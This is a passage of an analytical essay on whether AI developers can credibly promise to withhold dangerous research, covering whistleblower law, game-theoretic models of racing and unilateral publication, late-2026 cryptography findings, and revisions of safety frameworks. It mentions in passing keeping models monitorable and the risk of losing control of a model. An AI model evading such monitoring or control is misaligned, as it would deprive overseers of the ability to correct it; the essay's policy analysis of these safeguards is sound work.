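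British law gives some protection through the Employment Rights Act 1996, which, according to IBTimes UK, voids any term in an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An employee would have a good claim to protection for revealing that a company was about to publish a method for making a weapon, but might have none for revealing that it was withholding harmless research for profit and calling this a safety measure. This is because breaking a voluntary promise is not usually a crime or a breach of a legal duty.

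Even an unenforceable clause can deter employees, because few want to face an employer as rich as Google in court. One person who spoke to the Washington Post thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, its only purpose was to intimidate. Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Until then, the shares that helped to compensate researchers for secrecy also gave them a reason not to report what they had seen.

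## How competitors' behaviour affects the promise

A developer that stops publishing controls only its own papers. If a rival is about to publish the same method, withholding it protects few people, and the rival gets the credit. But if rivals keep their methods secret, publishing helps them and the developer gets no methods in return, so it has a selfish reason to keep its promise.

### Open rivals and secretive rivals

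In the earlier worked example, a developer that loses 1.5c a year to leaks (k = 1.5) closes on time, when its capability c reaches 4. Suppose a rival has an even chance of soon publishing the same results anyway. Half of the time the leak would have happened without the developer, so on average it loses only 0.75c a year by publishing. It still gains 6 a year because it gets the credit for being first, so it closes at c = 8, four years late.

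Outsiders still want the developer to stop publishing at c = 4, but its choice affects them less, because half of the harm and half of the benefit would have come anyway. At c = 6, another year of its publishing does them a net harm of 1 instead of 2. An open rival therefore makes breaking the promise more tempting, but it also makes the breach less harmful, so outsiders have less reason to punish it.

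Secretive rivals, by contrast, give a developer reason to stop publishing sooner. Bostrom pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so a developer that publishes keeps some of its lead. But a secretive rival can combine the published idea with its own hidden ones, and the developer can't do the same. If this raises k from 0.5 to 1.5, a developer that would have stopped publishing eight years late stops on time. The developer may also gain less from publishing, because researchers who want to publish have fewer other employers to choose from. Each developer that stops publishing therefore gives the remaining ones more reason to follow, and they may withhold harmless research too.

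Both effects can occur at once. One developer that keeps publishing can make withholding nearly useless against misuse, even if all the others are secretive and commercial pressure to stop publishing is strong.

### When one developer can decide for everyone

Suppose five developers hold the same dangerous result, and each independently withholds it with probability 0.9. The probability that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. For a 90% chance that all five withhold the result, each would have to withhold it with probability of about 0.98.

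These figures assume the developers decide independently. If all five relied on the same outside assessment of the danger, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that all withhold could be as high as 0.9. But each developer may have to decide again every year, as its staff and finances change. If each withholds with probability 0.9 every time, the chance that the result is still secret after three years is 21%.

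The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Nobody in the example has bad motives. When several people can each act alone and all make some errors of judgement, the one who most underestimates the danger will act, so the group acts more often than it should.

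Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by discussing the decision or voting on it. In the example, if each of the five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe, requiring a majority vote to publish reduces the chance of publication from 41% to under 1%. Giving every developer a veto would reduce it further, but could also block harmless results. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

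A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, by asking why nobody else has published the result. The others may not have it, or they may have it and think it dangerous. Their silence is much weaker evidence of danger when they may only be protecting their sales.

Nuclear physicists faced the problem in 1939, as the historian Spencer Weart recounted in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to keep quiet if fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, which could lead to a bomb. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their own results in March, and Szilard's allies cabled Joliot's team asking it to do the same. Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was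 reasonable but too late because news of related American work had already reached the press. His team published its estimate of the number of neutrons in April, and the New York physicists published theirs too. Physicists began coordinating their restraint in 1940, after the war had begun, when the American physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journal editors to refer sensitive papers on uranium to a committee.

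Breit's arrangement had an advantage over Szilard's request because journal editors could withhold physicists' papers from publication. An AI developer today can publish on its own website, so journal editors could not stop it.

### What racing developers need to know

Competition can also affect how cautious a developer can be without falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between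 the teams.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its victory would then be worth about s − Δ to it.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s is greater than Δ/e.
4. The leader keeps its lead by choosing s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

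With e = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%. If the leader publishes a method that cuts its lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. The model quantifies Bostrom's worry about tight races.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about capabilities can also increase the risk. Suppose e = 1 and each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead but must take large risks when the race is close. Close races are more common, so the average risk is higher, at 67%.

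Rivals can often use a research paper to catch up and to learn how far the developer has got. A developer that withholds its methods but advertises its test scores still reveals its progress. The model is too simple to show how much this matters in practice, because in it only one team can win, the winner takes everything, and nobody can misuse a published result. It also gives no reason to withhold how a safeguard works, and publishing this could let a team be careful without slowing down so much.

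### A developer that commits in advance

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that fixes its policy before anyone else acts. The policy governs access to a model that can find software flaws, rather than publication. The developer chooses a number of weeks, W, during which only defenders can use the new model and attackers have to use the previous one. It picks the W that maximises the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for each week of delay.

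Defenders need a head start because they have more to do. They have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and build an exploit. Each step has some chance of success each week. Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview imply that an attacker with the model takes about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender takes about ten to ship a patch. But an attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6 takes nearly twelve weeks, so a defender who has Mythos will usually finish first.

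In Landolt and colleagues' simulations, defenders gained little when both sides got a better model. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks became more frequent and defenders' losses hardly changed. When only defenders had Mythos, their losses fell from 13.2 to 9.5, where 1 is the damage an unpatched flaw does in a week. The best period of exclusive access to Mythos was 24 weeks when defenders had two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when they had one. When the researchers varied their estimates at random, some period of exclusive access was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

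The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks, because the probabilities came from five copies of GPT-5.1 that read test results while playing different security experts, and no public data exist on what a week of delay costs a developer. Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer keeps to its window, so they do not explain what would make such a promise credible. They found that the best window gets shorter as delay becomes more expensive, but they leave competition between developers to future work. If a rival released a similar model in week five, attackers would have what the developer was keeping from them. The developer would then lose customers with each further week it waited, while protecting hardly anyone.

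The same order can work for papers if the developer first shows a dangerous result to the people who can fix the problem. The developer is then promising to publish later rather than never. Software researchers have long made similar promises, usually with a 90-day deadline. This approach does not help when nobody can build a defence, and each person who reads the draft could leak it.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

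Anthropic has used advance disclosure for its cryptography research. According to its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, it sent its attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to the scheme's designers in June 2026, before making it public. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic gave a new set of results to several outside cryptographers, including some CIRG members, on 16 November.

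The results concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to resist future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on it. Cryptographers also discussed the findings at a private meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and news of them leaked before publication (The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that by the end of the month, people were speculating that AI companies had found a way to break modern cryptography altogether.

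On 30 November Anthropic published four papers. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces most of Anthropic's statement, in which the company said, "The results do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems." One paper describes an attack that would beat known methods on a quantum computer, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said this attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind behind both standards, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

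CIRG agreed that the attack is far from practical but expected somebody to improve it soon. That is a reason to be careful about publishing even a harmless attack, since other people can build on it, but also a reason to publish early, since the people who run these systems need years to replace their encryption. CIRG welcomed the disclosure and asked AI developers to report their failed attacks too, including how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks give criminals little help and show everybody else which systems have held up.

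Also on 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematics that could break encryption. According to the Free Press Journal, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and told staff to avoid subjects including lattices. Reports citing The Information's story added that OpenAI had put its research on breaking encryption on a "need to know" basis. OpenAI did not confirm any of this publicly, and the reporter said the company had not stopped its cryptography work entirely. *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, a report on Chen's message by the Dutch agency ANP, also relies on The Information, so it is not independent confirmation. The shared date does not show that either company was reacting to the other.

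If the report is accurate, OpenAI restricted the research itself. This is safer in one respect than withholding papers, because nobody can leak a result that does not exist. But a developer that avoids a subject cannot warn anyone about the weaknesses in it, and a less careful rival may find them first.

Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, links this warning to the four papers. The link is doubtful, because Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, and new National Security Agency guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed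 the government's advice to adopt those standards quickly, but OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* does not mention any unpublished findings.

The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) carries a Reuters report with two further claims that nobody had officially confirmed. The Financial Times attributed the undisclosed discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted both companies to slow their cryptography research and coordinate it with the agency. If both newspapers are right, two fierce rivals were withholding dangerous results at the same time, with a government agency in a role similar to that of Breit's committee. The restraint may be temporary, since Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that there was time "before any potential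 techniques are released".

### Promises that depend on others joining

A developer that fears its rivals can promise to withhold a result on the condition that they withhold it too. Whether it will want to keep that promise depends on what it gains by being the only one to publish. Suppose several developers have the same result, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Nobody else publishes | Somebody else publishes |
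|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds | 3 | 0 |
| The developer publishes | 2 | 1 |

If the developer is sure that the others will withhold the result, it prefers to withhold it too, because its payoff is then 3 instead of 2. If it expects one of them to publish, it prefers to publish. Withholding is better when the chance that all the others withhold is above one half. With five developers who each withhold with probability 0.9, the chance that the other four all withhold is 66%, so the promise holds. With ten equally reliable developers, the chance that the other nine all withhold is 39%, so the promise fails.

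A conditional promise helps here because it gives each developer a reason to trust the others. It does not help if the credit for publishing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. The developer then prefers to publish no matter what the others do, and only an outside penalty or enough future dealings with its rivals would hold it back.

The promise also depends on what the developers can observe. Everyone can immediately see a published paper, but it is much harder to tell whether the paper crossed the agreed trigger, or whether a rival quietly sold the method to a customer. Developers may not even know who has the result and therefore needs to join the promise. Asking around is risky, because anyone who learns that a result exists also learns where to look. And in the race model, developers who prove their capabilities to one another may become less cautious.

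One solution is an outside inspector who sees each developer's unpublished results and reports only whether the developer has kept its promise. Developers have begun to admit inspectors, but with limits. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, with exceptions including its model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

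Limits on access are a serious obstacle when the promise concerns how models are designed. OpenAI's research leaders said that keeping advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can follow how they reach their answers, "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". They were responding to a dispute over the company's firing of three safety researchers. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had been pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety. Whichever account is right, developers could not rely on such a commitment unless somebody trustworthy could inspect the designs.

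The parties also need a way to respond when one of them breaks the agreement. The others could stop sharing safety research with the culprit or deny it early access to their models. Retaliating by publishing a different dangerous result would harm the public too. A rival's breach should release the others only from withholding the result it published, because keeping that result secret no longer protects anyone. A broader condition, like some of the escape clauses in developers' safety frameworks, would let one paper end everyone's restraint.

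Waiting for others can also become an excuse, since every developer can truthfully say that the rest have not joined. One developer can end the wait by taking a limited step first. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, reports that Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the initial training of new ones by at least six weeks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legal limits on everyone. A developer could likewise withhold one class of results for a fixed period, and keep withholding them only if its rivals follow. It would risk losing some credit and recruits, but only for that period.

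## What charters and published policies can bind

A developer can publish a written promise without waiting for its rivals or getting anyone else's agreement. It can also rewrite the promise later on its own, unless the text gives someone else a say. How firmly the promise binds therefore depends a good deal on its wording.

### What the wording has to settle

OpenAI's Charter only forecast that the company would publish less. This invented clause comes closer to a binding rule:

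> If an outside laboratory finds that a model trained with a new method could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus, no employee may publish the method or its code without the publication officer's written consent. The company must give a year's public notice before changing any part of this rule.

The clause has a trigger (a model's ability to help make a virus), a measurement (the laboratory's finding), a named decision-maker, a consequence and a rule for amending it. A developer that regrets its promise can look for a way around each.

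A developer can reinterpret the trigger, perhaps in good faith. Anthropic has done so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. In February 2026 Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April it explained that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added in version 3.4 that a model would not cross the threshold while overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Both changes ruled out readings under which a model would have crossed sooner. Anthropic explained them publicly and admitted that the threshold was hard to define. But any company close to a trigger will find reasonable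 arguments about what the trigger means, and it has more to gain from those that move the trigger further away.

Tests can be late, weak or inconclusive. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, but omissions like these make a model look safer than it is. According to Anthropic (2026), its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial takes so long that more powerful models exist before it ends. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. A policy on publishing needs a similar rule for unclear results, or the developer can keep publishing while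 the tests remain inconclusive.

A test measures what a model can do, but the danger of publishing a paper depends on what its readers can build with it, which nobody can test beforehand. The hypothetical clause relies instead on tests of a model that the developer has already trained with the paper's method. This is a crude measure, since a dangerous model can be trained with a harmless method.

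The person responsible for stopping a plan may depend on the people who made it. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models and also interprets the policy where it requires judgement. Naming someone still helps, because staff and reporters know whom to ask. If nobody is responsible, each manager can say the decision was someone else's.

A promised consequence binds a developer very little if its verb is weak. A developer that promises to "review" a paper can do so in one meeting and publish it the next day. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in some cases that its firmer commitments do not cover, and no outsider could show that it had failed to consider it. A consequence can also be too narrow. If a rule covers only papers, a researcher can still describe the method in a talk.

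Finally, the developer can change the rule. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but need not publish it earlier, so it could change a threshold in the same week it expected to cross it. The invented clause requires a year's notice, which is a version of the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended. This requirement must also apply to changes to the notice period, because otherwise the company could abolish the notice period first and then change the rule without waiting.

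### Two policies against publishing

At least two AI organisations have adopted written limits on their own publishing. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI do what people intend. In November 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

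Soares argued that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. Interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, makes a computation more trustworthy but never faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them widely. Probability theory does not by itself let a computer recognise a cat, but it was central to how researchers discovered the methods that do. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the systems it feared. It could take years to find out which kind of ideas they were. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry whether an idea was safe to share.

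Some of his reasons for secrecy had nothing to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, and he thought MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to them. But he expected secrecy to make recruiting, fundraising and getting scientific feedback harder. Although MIRI had no product and strongly feared AI, these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, and it went ahead partly because money had become less scarce.

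Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divided the company's research into three areas: capabilities, which makes AI systems better at tasks in general; alignment capabilities, which develops methods for training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless; and alignment science, which checks whether those methods work. Anthropic wrote, "We generally don't publish this kind of work" about capabilities research, explaining that it did not want to speed up AI progress.

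| | MIRI, 2018 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Most results found at MIRI | Capabilities research |
| Trigger | None; applied at once | None; described current practice |
| Exceptions | By explicit decision | Implied by "generally" |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Rule for amendment | None | None |

Neither MIRI nor Anthropic had to carry out a promise years after making it, since MIRI restricted publication immediately and Anthropic had already done so. Their policies are therefore better evidence about whether an organisation that restricts publication will continue to do so than about whether an open one will stop publishing.

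Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether MIRI kept to its policy. If MIRI publishes a paper, it may have made the explicit decision that the policy allows, and if it withholds a result, outsiders don't know. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who welcomed the policy partly because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. But secret research leaves outsiders little data to examine. Soares had also justified the policy on the grounds that MIRI's strength was research and not outreach. By 2024 MIRI was turning towards policy work and outreach, according to the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. This change does not show whether the old policy still applies, because an organisation can campaign in public and still withhold its technical results.

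Anthropic's sentence about capabilities research was still on its website in July 2026, and the company's very low transparency index score for disclosing how it built its model is broadly consistent with it. However, Anthropic can easily keep to the sentence because it decides which work counts as capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer and also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people dispute whether this "really" was safety research, and says that it was. That may well be right, but a company that classifies its own research can publish or withhold most of it without contradicting itself.

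Anthropic also has more reason to keep quiet than it had in 2023, since its methods are now worth a great deal to its competitors. Its restraint in releasing models, which would have cost it sales, seems to have lasted less well. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the post, the company then released models that did so, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An impression is hard to prove, and Anthropic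 had promised in writing only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". If the allegation is fair, Anthropic kept quiet about its methods, which suited its business, but stopped holding back its models.

### How developers revise their own promises

Few developers have written policies on publishing, so the best evidence about how well such promises last comes from safety frameworks. These frameworks concern training and releasing models and do not commit developers to stop publishing research, but they are comparable because developers write them for themselves, before the dangers they address have arrived.

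In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that could be found. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, sentence by sentence, and traced 710 commitments to see whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what the consequences were.

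Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Many commitments stayed the same. The earlier versions in the twelve pairs contained about 540 commitments, and developers weakened, removed or moved 230 of them, or just over 40%.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only a developer's published account of its revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, would learn of each change. For 64% of material changes, the account did not fully identify what had changed and in which direction. In some of these cases, the developer mentioned the general kind of commitment but left readers to find the details. Developers did not mention 30% of material changes even in general terms.

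| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |

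Developers were also less open about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at substantially accelerating AI research "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with "historical rates", without a number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI's trial version included a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this among the twelve changes it listed.

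The study has serious limits. Claude, Anthropic's own model, assisted with the first round of coding, and the reliability checks also used Claude models. Zhu wrote the coding rules, and nobody else coded the changes independently. The models' ratings often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly identified a change, so the 64% is less reliable than the 75%. The 64% also depends on how finely the text is divided, and falls to 49% when whole sections are the unit. A simple count gives a small loss of detail the same weight as the loss of a central promise. Zhu does not claim that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write a list of changes may just remember best the changes they are proud of.

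A promise to stop publishing might last longer than these commitments did, because withholding a paper is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than halting the training of a new model. But it might also be easier to abandon, because regulators, journalists and researchers read safety frameworks closely, while almost nobody watches publication policies. OpenAI's early statement that it would not keep information private for private benefit disappeared, and few people noticed.

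### Anthropic's promise to pause

Zhu counts more weakened commitments in Anthropic's February 2026 revision than in any other. That revision also removed the company's promise to pause, the best-known promise in any safety framework. The original policy of September 2023 set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

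In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and made most of the demanding safeguards recommendations. It now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will delay until it can too.

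Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had found it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights against the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, which is Bostrom's worry about close races. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

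The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had simply broken its word, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but expected to change his mind once he did, so he had his sailors tie him up to keep him from steering towards them.

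In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and, by its own account, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. It considered keeping the old promise on paper and defining the highest safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

But the timing fits the pattern that makes such promises hard to believe. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Competition was also foreseeable. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then. Its promise was therefore least reliable at the highest levels of capability, where outsiders had most reason to want it.

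### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same worry by adding an escape clause, which releases a developer from its promise in stated circumstances. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

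These conditions make the clause much better than an unconditional right to follow competitors. The public acknowledgement is particularly useful because OpenAI could not use the clause without telling everyone. But OpenAI still decides whether all the other conditions are met, and it would be deciding while a rival was taking its customers.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 3.0 also have opposite defaults when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival's release has changed the risks. Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear evidence about its lead or strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. OpenAI's default is safer for a promise to stop publishing, because developers usually can't see what results their rivals are withholding.

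A developer may soon be able to invoke even a well-drafted escape clause, because the chance that at least one rival has met the clause's condition grows every year. If invoking the clause releases the developer from its whole promise, the promise will probably lapse before it matters.

### What a public text adds

In 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing their models and protecting the weights, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores show that a company can sign a public promise without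 disclosing enough for outsiders to tell whether it has kept it. A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail.

Outsiders could nevertheless score the companies, because there was a text to compare them with. Nobody could have scored Google DeepMind this way when it made its researchers wait six months to publish, because it had published no rule about what it would withhold. A written standard also helps people inside the company. Anthropic found its late tests in 2024 by comparing its conduct with its policy, and its staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Its remedy was less impressive, since it doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work, and readers can judge that argument because both versions of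 the policy are public.

To keep a standard visible, a developer has to show what it changes. The simplest way is to publish a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, though not for version 3.0. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic also keeps a public log for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as nonbinding. In May 2026 it recorded there that it had decided not to set a new goal on data retention and had removed the old text from the page. A developer could keep a similar log for a publication policy with almost no effort. In some places, the law already requires developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks.

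People can punish a visible breach, but they may not want to. Anthropic drew a good deal of criticism when it changed its policy in February, but the market valued the company at $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors may even have preferred a company that had not promised to stop. The penalty would have to come from people who lose something when the promise fails, such as staff, customers who care about safety, or regulators.

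Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases and its six-week training delay. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. He also introduced a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A developer can evidently show restraint after deleting its promise to do so. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these measures, that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In this case Anthropic was willing, and it chose the length of the delay itself. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic resumes general releases too soon only if it states beforehand what has to be in place.

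## What boards, trusts and safety committees can bind

A developer that expects to regret its promise to stop publishing can hand the decision to a board, trust or committee that gains nothing from further publishing. Such a body has little reason to interpret the condition for stopping in a way that lets publishing continue. But the developer usually creates the body, pays for it and supplies its information, so the developer may be able to take the decision back.

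### Choosing a stricter judge

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. Governments are tempted to raise employment with surprise inflation. People expect this and set wages accordingly, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. A banker who dislikes inflation more is less tempted, and people who know this expect less inflation.

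A simplified textbook version shows why the banker can also be too strict. Employment rises when inflation is higher than people expected, and falls when a shock, u, hits the economy. Society wants employment to be g above its normal level. Its loss is the square of the shortfall from that goal plus the square of inflation. If the banker multiplies the inflation part by λ, he chooses

inflation = g/λ + u/(1 + λ)

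People expect the g/λ part, so it does no good. The u/(1 + λ) part helps by cushioning the shock. A stricter banker reduces both. With g = 1 and a shock variance of 1, society's average losses are as follows, leaving out a loss of 1 that is the same under every banker.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Loss from expected inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (same as society) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
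| λ = 3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best weight here is a little over 3. Rogoff likewise concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

A developer could let a similar delegate decide when to stop publishing. In the earlier worked example, a panel that counted the harm to outsiders double would close at c = 2 instead of 4. Closing at 2, whether through a panel or a fixed ceiling, would hurt outsiders far less than closing eight years late, so choosing people who are too cautious is a fairly small mistake in that example.

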